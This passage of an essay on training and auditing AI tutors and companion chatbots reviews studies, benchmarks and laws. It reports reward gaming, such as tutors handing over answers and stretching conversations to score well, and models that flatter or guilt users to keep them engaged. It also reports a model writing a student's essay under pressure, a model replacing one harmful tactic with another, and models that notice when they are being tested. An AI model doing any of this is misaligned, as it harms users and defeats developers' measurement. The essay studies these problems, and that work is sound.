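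Without penalties, the new test didn't stop tutors from giving away answers. In the smallest model the researchers trained, the full method produced a gain of 0.25, and the tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. Removing the penalties left the gain nearly the same (0.23), but the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. The simulated student gained about as much whether it worked out the answer or copied it, presumably because a solution copied into its own messages remains visible during the test. Giving away the answer therefore had little effect on the tutor's reward, so training without the penalties didn't discourage it.

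The largest model, Eduardo-27B, changed in ways that nobody had specified. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions from 23% to 41%, but it stopped setting independent work. The benefits of working alone appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. Training on a well-designed test therefore removed the step that prepares students to work without a tutor. The reward also didn't count encouragement, which stayed at about 2% of the model's moves.

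Separate benchmarks suggest that the method improves teaching. A scoring model rated Eduardo-27B's replies above those of human teachers in 89% of cases, compared with 82% before training. But the experiment that removed the penalties used one model size and one training run, and all the training used the same fixed simulated student. That student's gains are also a crude measure of teaching. When Macina and colleagues tested an earlier TutorRL model on it, the student still gained 0.13, although by their judge's definition the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. The original researchers had counted far fewer such cases with a different judge, so the rate depends heavily on how the judge defines giving away the solution.

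### A rubric, a realistic student and a live school

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a tutor for the quality of its teaching instead of the student's score. A language model grades each complete conversation on eight criteria, including accuracy, withholding the answer, guiding questions, prompting students to reflect on their own thinking, and emotional support. These criteria cover some of what Eduardo's reward missed. Training raised the tutor's average grade from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, as scored by an outside model. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL in 64% of cases and its starting model in 31%. They preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, two general models given tutoring instructions, to PEARL.

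PEARL was not directly rewarded for keeping students talking, but when training on the rubric began, the average conversation grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds because longer conversations scored better. The researchers had to add a penalty for extra turns, which brought the average back to 6.9 rounds. Scores for guiding questions and adaptation to the student fell by a few points, but the overall grade held up. A developer who removes minutes from the reward should therefore still check whether another criterion indirectly rewards longer conversations.

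Graders are also least reliable on close comparisons, which become more common as training improves the tutor. PEARL's grading model agreed with teachers on 94% of the pairs of conversations that differed clearly in quality, but on only 69% of the close pairs.

A general model can play a student who makes mistakes, but they may not be the mistakes that real students make. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on the records of real chess players, English learners and maths students. In chess, the simulators predicted a given player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given information about the player and prompted to imitate them.

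They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The simulator starts from a real player's bad move, reads the tutor's explanation and chooses again, and a chess engine measures how much better the new move is. Competitive players judged 90.5% of the resulting explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

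The comparison also favours StudentSim because its tutor had a reward for following the intended teaching style and a penalty for misdescribing the board, while the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 had neither. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from that penalty rather than from the more realistic student. Yang and colleagues reply that they could add these checks only because they had access to the simulator's inner workings. The test has the same weakness as TutorRL's, because the student reconsiders the same position with the explanation in view. It measures whether the player corrects one move, but not whether they would find a similar move next week.

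Only one of these projects, *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), trained on real students as well as simulated ones. It left the tutor's model unchanged and trained a program to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions. The reward was a score based on 14 features of the conversation, such as whether the student showed understanding. In simulation, the program scored 0.694 and the company's usual instructions scored 0.647. Among 359 Dutch high-school students, the program scored 0.565 and the usual instructions scored 0.569.

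The researchers also recorded whether students went on to practice exercises, which is a better measure of engagement than minutes because it means leaving the chat to do some work. The two versions had similar rates, with 19.1% and 19.6% of conversations leading to exercises. The rate was 28.1% when the program sometimes tried instructions other than those it usually chose, but this difference could be due to chance. Few students did the exercises, so the researchers had only 56 observations for comparing accuracy, and they found no significant difference. The practice rate could also be gamed, since the tutor decides when to bring up the practice button.

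The live trial is a reason for caution about the other results. Eduardo, PEARL and the chess tutor all improved by their developers' measures, but none of the studies tested real students working without the tutor.

### Fast rewards and slow ones

Training a model on test scores is fairer than training it on thumbs-up ratings, but it needs far more students. A student can rate a particular reply within seconds, whereas her test score arrives a week later and reflects every reply she read, as well as her sleep, her teacher and her luck with the questions.

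Some rough figures show the difference. Suppose a better way of giving hints raises the chance that a student answers one test question correctly from 60% to 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 4,100 students in each group. If the new hints instead raised the share of thumbs-up ratings by the same amount, and each student rated 50 replies, about 80 students per group would do. (One student's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, but still much smaller than 4,100.)

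More data can fix only one of these problems, because with enough students, the luck in the test scores averages out. But if students like the hints that give away the most, more ratings will only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Training on a flawed measure also makes the measure worse over time, because the model keeps finding replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

A compromise is to use the slow measure to correct the fast one. A developer could test a few thousand students after a week, find out which features of their conversations predict the results, and reward those features in daily training. Chang and colleagues did something similar in the Dutch project by weighting their 14 features according to how well each matched human judgements of learning. But a feature may predict learning only until the model is trained to produce it. Students who explain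 their reasoning tend to learn more, but a tutor that requires an explanation of every step may get one-line explanations from bored students. The developer would have to repeat the delayed test after each round of training and drop features that no longer predict the results.

### What could serve as a companion's exam?

A supervised exam can't show whether the man in the new city is better off, so the table lists four measures a developer might use instead.

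| Possible reward | Delay | What else could change it | How a companion could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement: is he glad of the time he spent? | Days to weeks | His mood that day, shame, pride in his own choices | Flatter him, or make him feel he would be betraying it by complaining |
| Progress on his own goals | Weeks | His motivation, luck, how hard the goals were | Steer him towards easy goals, or do the work for him |
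| Well-being at follow-up | Months | A new job, a breakup, the season | Drive away its unhappiest users, so that they are missing from the average |
| Contact with other people | Weeks | Moving house, illness, a sociable colleague | Nag him into meetings he doesn't want, or encourage him to exaggerate |

Later endorsement comes closest to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by considered preferences, and it lets each person judge by their own standards. But it is still a form of approval, and a companion that has convinced the man that nobody else understands him would probably get an excellent rating two weeks later. It would help if someone other than the companion asked for the rating, at a time the companion couldn't predict, and asked about specific evenings instead of the whole relationship. These changes would reduce flattery more than dependence.

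Progress on the user's own goals is harder to fake and more like the exam a tutor's student takes. If a user says in his first week that he wants to know three people by spring, the developer can ask him in April how many he knows. The user, not the companion, should be able to change the goal and decide whether he has met it. The reward should also be lower when the companion writes his messages for him than when it helps him write them, or training would encourage passive consumption. This measure doesn't cover people who want company and have no goals, and rewarding a companion for giving them goals would be paternalistic in a way they might reasonably object to.

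Well-being matters most, but it is the worst of the four for training. People often start using a companion when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Only a randomly assigned comparison group can separate this recovery from the companion's effect. That effect is also likely to be small. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm and cold versions differed in their effect on emotional health by at most about 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take about 6,300 people per group. The developer would also have to follow everyone assigned to each version, including those who quit. Otherwise a companion could raise its average well-being score by upsetting people until they left. Well-being is therefore more useful for deciding whether to stop a harmful version than for rewarding individual replies.

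Contact with other people has some experimental support, since students in Li's experiment became less lonely by texting a fellow student. But rewarding contact means counting every meeting as good. A woman who leaves a violent partner may see fewer people for a while and be much better off, and some people are content with two friends. A phone could count calls and visits more accurately than its owner could remember them, but few people would want their companion's developer to have that record. Contact is probably most useful as a check on the other measures. If users say they are delighted with a companion but see fewer people every month, the developer should find out why.

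### Two replies to the same message

Suppose the man writes at ten in the evening that nobody at work ever talks to him. In reply A, the model tells him that his colleagues don't deserve him and that it has been thinking about something he said yesterday. In reply B, it says that this sounds lonely, asks whether he would still like to write to the colleague who mentioned the climbing club, helps him improve his own two-line message, and wishes him good night.

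In this invented example, a developer randomly gives 1,000 users replies like A for two weeks and another 1,000 users replies like B. At the end, users report in an independent survey whether they have taken a step towards a goal they set at the start. Those who don't answer count as having taken no step.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per evening | 34 | 12 |
| Users who took a step towards their goal | 22% | 31% |

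Training will make replies like A more common if it rewards minutes spent, and replies like B if it rewards progress. With only 100 users per group, A would come out ahead on progress by chance about 7% of the time, so the developer needs the larger groups.

Many companies would be tempted to reward both progress and time spent. Suppose the reward is the share of users who made progress, plus a weight w for each minute. A scores 0.22 + 34w and B scores 0.31 + 12w, so A wins whenever w is greater than 0.09/22, or about 0.004. A developer who values one extra minute as much as 0.5 percentage points of progress will therefore train the companion to keep the man talking. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, where an additional reward helped to bring out behavior that the main reward had kept in check.

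Real training is harder than this example because the survey result covers two weeks of conversation and doesn't show which of several hundred replies affected it. A model could learn which replies mattered only from a very large number of users whose conversations varied. A company could use the result much sooner to choose between two finished versions, because an A/B test assigns people at random and makes only one comparison.

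### Rewarding growth or forbidding harm

Developers could also keep the reward unchanged and forbid tactics they know are harmful, such as guilt appeals when a user says good night. This requires no follow-up surveys, works from the first day, and doesn't impose anyone's idea of a good life.

A model still trained on the old reward can replace one harmful behaviour with another. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the flight-booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Similarly, if developers forbid a companion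 from using guilt appeals but still reward it for time spent, it might learn to stop every story just before the end.

Rules alone don't make a model useful either. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained a tutor only to satisfy the judges. It gave away the solution in 3.4% of conversations, but it raised the student's success rate by only 7.6 percentage points, less than the model did before any training. Similarly, with real students in the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor prevented the harm of copied answers but didn't improve exam scores.

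But a model rewarded for growth still needs rules. Eduardo's developers had an unusually good test, and without penalties their tutor still gave away most of the answers. A companion rewarded when the man goes to the climbing club could get him there by shaming him. Developers therefore need to penalise the tactics they can name and also stop rewarding time spent, which encourages those tactics.

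For a companion, the safest first step is to remove time spent and quick approval from the reward, and to choose between versions based on users' later answers about their own goals rather than how often they return. Developers of tutors can already do both, and can also test students a week later with the tool switched off.

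## What would an audit have to show?

Even a company that trains its model on something better than time spent can be wrong about what the product does to people. An audit would check those effects. The weakest evidence it could collect is how a reply reads. What the user does next is better evidence, and what the user can do without the AI is better still. The strongest evidence shows that the ability lasts and transfers to tasks the user hasn't practised.

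Suppose the tutor asks the algebra student where the 2 in 2x² + 7x + 3 could come from. A teacher can read that question and judge it a good hint. The student may then factor the expression, factor a similar one in a supervised test a week later, and in June recognise a quadratic in a problem about a rectangle. For the man in the new city, the corresponding steps might be a reply that mentions the climbing club, a message he sends his colleague, an invitation he writes alone, and friends he still has a year later.

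### How far up the ladder do studies of tutors go?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 87.5% evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 38.6% reported a downstream outcome, such as whether the learner completed a task. Only nine studies (10.2%) had all four parts of the case for an adaptive tutor: an estimate of what the learner knew, an action adapted to that estimate, an explicit teaching policy and an outcome.

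The reviewers also sorted the studies by the strongest claim each one supports.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies | Studies that reach at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| A component or single reply works as intended | 12 | 88 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 |
| Learners behave differently or do better on the task | 17 | 27 |
| Real people learn more | 9 | 10 |
| The learning lasts or transfers | 1 | 1 |

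Adak and colleagues stress that these are not failure rates, because someone who builds a simulated student may never have meant to measure human learning. The ladder doesn't rank research quality either, since a careful study of replies can be better run than a sloppy classroom trial. But of the 34 studies that reported an outcome, only ten measured whether people learned, and only one measured whether the learning lasted or transferred.

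### Why can't a good reply stand in for a good result?

Something can go wrong at every step. Students may not use a good tutor. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring. Students may also use a tutor eagerly without learning more. A system called Ruffle&Riley increased engagement but gave no significant short-term advantage over reading. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same.

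It is tempting to assume that evidence for each step adds up to evidence for the whole ladder. Suppose that, across many tutors, the quality of replies has a correlation of 0.6 with how often students attempt problems themselves, and that such attempts have a correlation of 0.6 with exam results. If replies affected exams only through these attempts, quality and exam results would have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But replies may also affect exams in other ways. If the two known correlations are a and b, the third can be as low as

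ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

Students whose tutors give the best replies could do slightly worse on exams, perhaps because the explanations are so clear that the students never struggle with the method. An audit would have to include an exam to rule this out.

### Benchmarks for tutors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare models cheaply. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) use seven tasks to test whether a model can solve maths problems, find and correct a student's mistakes, and write what a teacher should say next. To score these teaching replies, they trained a model to rate replies that guide the student above replies that give the answer away. A tutor's score is the share of its replies that the scoring model rates above a real teacher's.

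Skill at maths was a poor guide to skill at teaching. A Qwen model specialised in maths solved 88% of the problems, but its replies beat the teachers' in only 6% of cases. A small general Llama model solved 60% of the problems, and its replies beat the teachers' in 64% of cases. GPT-4o's replies beat the teachers' in 50% of cases, rising to 82% when its instructions listed desirable behaviours, such as asking guiding questions. These models are now old, but the increase shows how much a score can depend on a few lines of instructions. An auditor therefore has to test the tutor that students use, with its own instructions, not just the underlying model.

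No student reads the replies in this benchmark. Its developers suggest using it to choose which models to try in studies with people, which is a sensible use for the lowest level of evidence. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) takes a broader view of teaching that includes setting suitable challenges. It gives models unfinished tutoring dialogues and judges the next reply against six teaching principles, so it also doesn't test how a student responds.

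### Benchmarks for companions

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how language models reply to 368 messages of the kind that people send to an AI companion. Three language models wrote the messages from descriptions of behaviour that the researchers had found in Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots. In one message, the user calls the AI the only one who truly understands them. Another language model labels each reply for traits that reinforce companionship, such as claiming feelings, and traits that maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to other people. All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries.

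Kaffee and colleagues' results are less uniform than their conclusion that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 set few boundaries when users disclosed problems such as anxiety, but it was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries than Claude when users disclosed problems.

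The scoring could also penalize challenge-matched companions for helpful questions. *INTIMA* counts follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs to know as a way of retaining users. A companion that asks the man whether he wrote to his colleague could therefore lose marks, even though the question might get him out of the house. To tell whether the question helps him or only keeps him talking, a reader would need to know what he does next.

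*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for manipulative design with 660 prompts in six categories, including flattery and user retention. A reply counts as "user retention" if it fosters a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one; the study did not measure whether users stayed longer. Across 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones, it found user retention in 77% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

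HumaneBench adds a test of how models respond to pressure from developers. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts, on matters such as body image and unhealthy attachment, that testers gave to 15 models. The models behaved acceptably by default, but ForkLog reports that 67% began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. Companion companies write their own instructions for models they often license from others, so a model's good default score is weak evidence of how an app will behave when its instructions tell it to keep people talking.

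HumaneBench tests models on single exchanges. One of its developers acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that finding out whether a model fosters dependence requires methods that track change over time.

#### ImpactBench

The largest of these tests, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), combined 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 criteria. For each criterion, a language model played a user in each of three situations, once as a teenager and once as an adult, in conversations of up to six turns. With ten models, this makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. Another language model judged whether each conversation showed the helpful or harmful behaviour in question.

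| Area | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |

The low scores for learning are consistent with the problem of passive consumption. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, so it would have passed a benchmark that scored only the first reply. Under pressure, it then wrote the whole essay and introduced it as "ready to paste in".

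The percentages don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. Some criteria are also doubtful. Models avoided inviting further conversation in only 1.7% of conversations, which suggests that the criterion catches ordinary politeness along with manipulation. Every model failed one set of planning criteria every time, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to re-examine the scoring before they blame the models. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but they found that the example conversations tested the criteria properly in only 20 of 33 assessments.

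Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, two of the researchers behind ImpactBench, had earlier discussed companions on the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Echo Chambers of One*. Maes called for benchmarks of how far an AI leads people towards socialising with others or pulls them away. ImpactBench partly does this by testing whether a model encourages human relationships, but its users are simulated, so it can't show whether people socialise more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure behaviour that may affect people, and that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. To measure what Maes called for, researchers would have to count how often people actually meet others.

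Simulated users may also miss how people shape the conversation. Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which his group told people that a chatbot was either caring, manipulative or just computer code. Everyone talked to the same model, but they addressed it differently, and it responded differently in turn.

### What could an audit of a real product include?

Outsiders can already test some of a finished app's behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, had a simulated user say goodbye to six companion apps. Their two raters agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, so this part of an audit is fairly reliable, and it takes little effort. But the number of manipulative replies is a weak guide to their effect. Complaints that the user was leaving too soon made up 34% of the manipulative replies, and hints at something the user would miss made up 16%. In the team's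 experiment with people, the hints kept users more than twice as long as the complaints did. Two apps with the same share of manipulative farewells could therefore differ greatly in how long they keep users.

A fuller audit would start with company records showing what the model's training rewarded, what instructions it runs on, and which measures the company uses to decide whether to release a new version. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had both favourable A/B tests and uneasy comments from expert testers, and an auditor should see both. The auditor also needs the company's unpublished experiments, because if a company tests 20 features that have no effect at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement by luck is about 40%.

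#### Random assignment to a less engaging version

Next, the company would randomly give some users a version without a feature that holds attention, such as streaks, unprompted messages or hints dropped when a user says goodbye. It probably runs this kind of experiment already and judges the results by retention. The audit would also measure what users gained.

| Time spent after removing the feature | Users' results | Likely meaning |
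|---|---|---|
| Falls | Same or better | The feature held people without helping them |
| Falls | Worse | The extra time was useful |
| Unchanged | Better | The feature did harm that usage figures don't reveal |

The Taipei tutor's choice of problems would probably belong in the second row, since students whose problems it chose practised longer and learned more. For a result to count as "same", the experiment has to be large enough to rule out a loss that matters. Otherwise, a company could pass by testing 30 people.

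For a tutor, the main result would be students' scores on a supervised test taken without the tutor, a week after practice and again at the end of term. Some questions should look different from anything in the app, to test for transfer. For a companion, the auditor could ask users about their own goals, their contact with other people and whether they are glad they spent the time. Users who want to get better at difficult conversations could also have one with a stranger, as Noora's users did.

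Measuring everyone before the experiment makes small effects much easier to find. In the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues, well-being at the start strongly predicted well-being at the end, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.73. If the correlation in an audit were that high, adjusting for people's starting scores would remove about 53% of the variance in final scores (0.73²). Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would then take about 2,900 people per group instead of 6,300.

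#### Planned breaks

An auditor could also invite users to take a two-week break from the companion or tutor and randomly choose who goes first. Those still waiting would be the comparison group, much as Zhao and colleagues compared a two-week break from AI assistants with a one-day break. The auditor would record loneliness, contact with others, and how many people meant to finish the break but couldn't, which is close to a direct test of whether users can control their use. For a student, the break would show whether she can still do her homework without the tutor.

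The auditor should exclude anyone who is in crisis or has no support at night except the app, so the audit would provide the least evidence about some of the app's most dependent users.

#### The heaviest users

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations in the heaviest 1% of users and raises it by 0.01 in everyone else. The average still rises by about 0.005, so a company that reported only the average would announce a small improvement.

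The auditor has to identify heavy users from their usage before the experiment. Otherwise a more compelling version would turn some moderate users into heavy ones, and the two groups of heavy users would no longer be comparable. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the auditor would need about 390 heavy users per version, or 780 in total. If heavy users are the top 1%, a random sample would have to include about 78,000 people to contain that many. With the company's logs, the auditor could recruit the 780 directly, inviting extra heavy users to allow for refusals.

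### Who could run it?

| Evidence | Who could collect it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to scripted users | Any researcher, journalist or consumer group | An ordinary account |
| What users do next | Universities, with users who donate data | Conversations and logs, with consent |
| Unaided performance | Schools and researchers | Control over who gets which version, and a supervised test |
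| Lasting effects and results for heavy users | An independent team or a regulator | Past logs, random assignment within the app, and a way to reach people who quit |

Schools are well placed to audit tutors because they already set exams and can withhold a contract. Companions are bought by individual users, who don't have that leverage, and only the company can randomly assign versions in its app. Fang and colleagues' trial with OpenAI is a precedent for cooperation, but a company can refuse to cooperate, or stop when the results look bad. The auditor should therefore register in advance which outcomes the trial will measure, and have the right to publish all findings after removing personal data. A regulator could compel access, though few would have the staff to run such trials themselves.

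Random assignment of real users has another advantage over benchmarks, because the users' conversations are ordinary ones and not tests. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't be sure how far this affected their results.

### What do the laws require?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion law, requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Companies must also publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

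From July 2027, companies must also report each year how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts and how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if detection improves, or if the system refers people who don't need it. The report is limited to the listed items, so it can't include evidence that users are better off.

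According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, with a public summary, and reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable times. The enacted text includes neither requirement. The rule on rewards would have addressed the same kind of uncertainty that makes slot machines absorbing.

In September 2026, the governor signed a second law, SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. California's laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. An earlier draft of the bill included annual independent audits, according to a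 California Legislature committee analysis. Such audits would be most useful if they covered what happens to users, because checking only that a safety plan exists does not reach the first step of the ladder.

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Unlike California's break reminder, this notice is for adults as well.

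Kran and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to choose freely, but the ban applies only where the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A hint that delays someone by a minute and a half probably wouldn't cause that much harm. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that assess students to steer their learning. These systems face duties on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, although the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. The accuracy duty wouldn't ensure that students learn, because a tutor could be accurate about every equation and still leave them unable to solve one alone.

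In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that come closest to the concerns of companion research. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence, and let people leave an emotional companion without obstruction. They could not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The final rules may differ.

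All of these provisions concern disclosure, safety or harm, and none requires a company to measure whether its users benefit. Governments could already require this for tutors by making a delayed, supervised test a condition of selling to public schools. Researchers haven't agreed on a test of benefit for companions, so a law could begin by requiring companies to disclose what they reward and what their own experiments have found.
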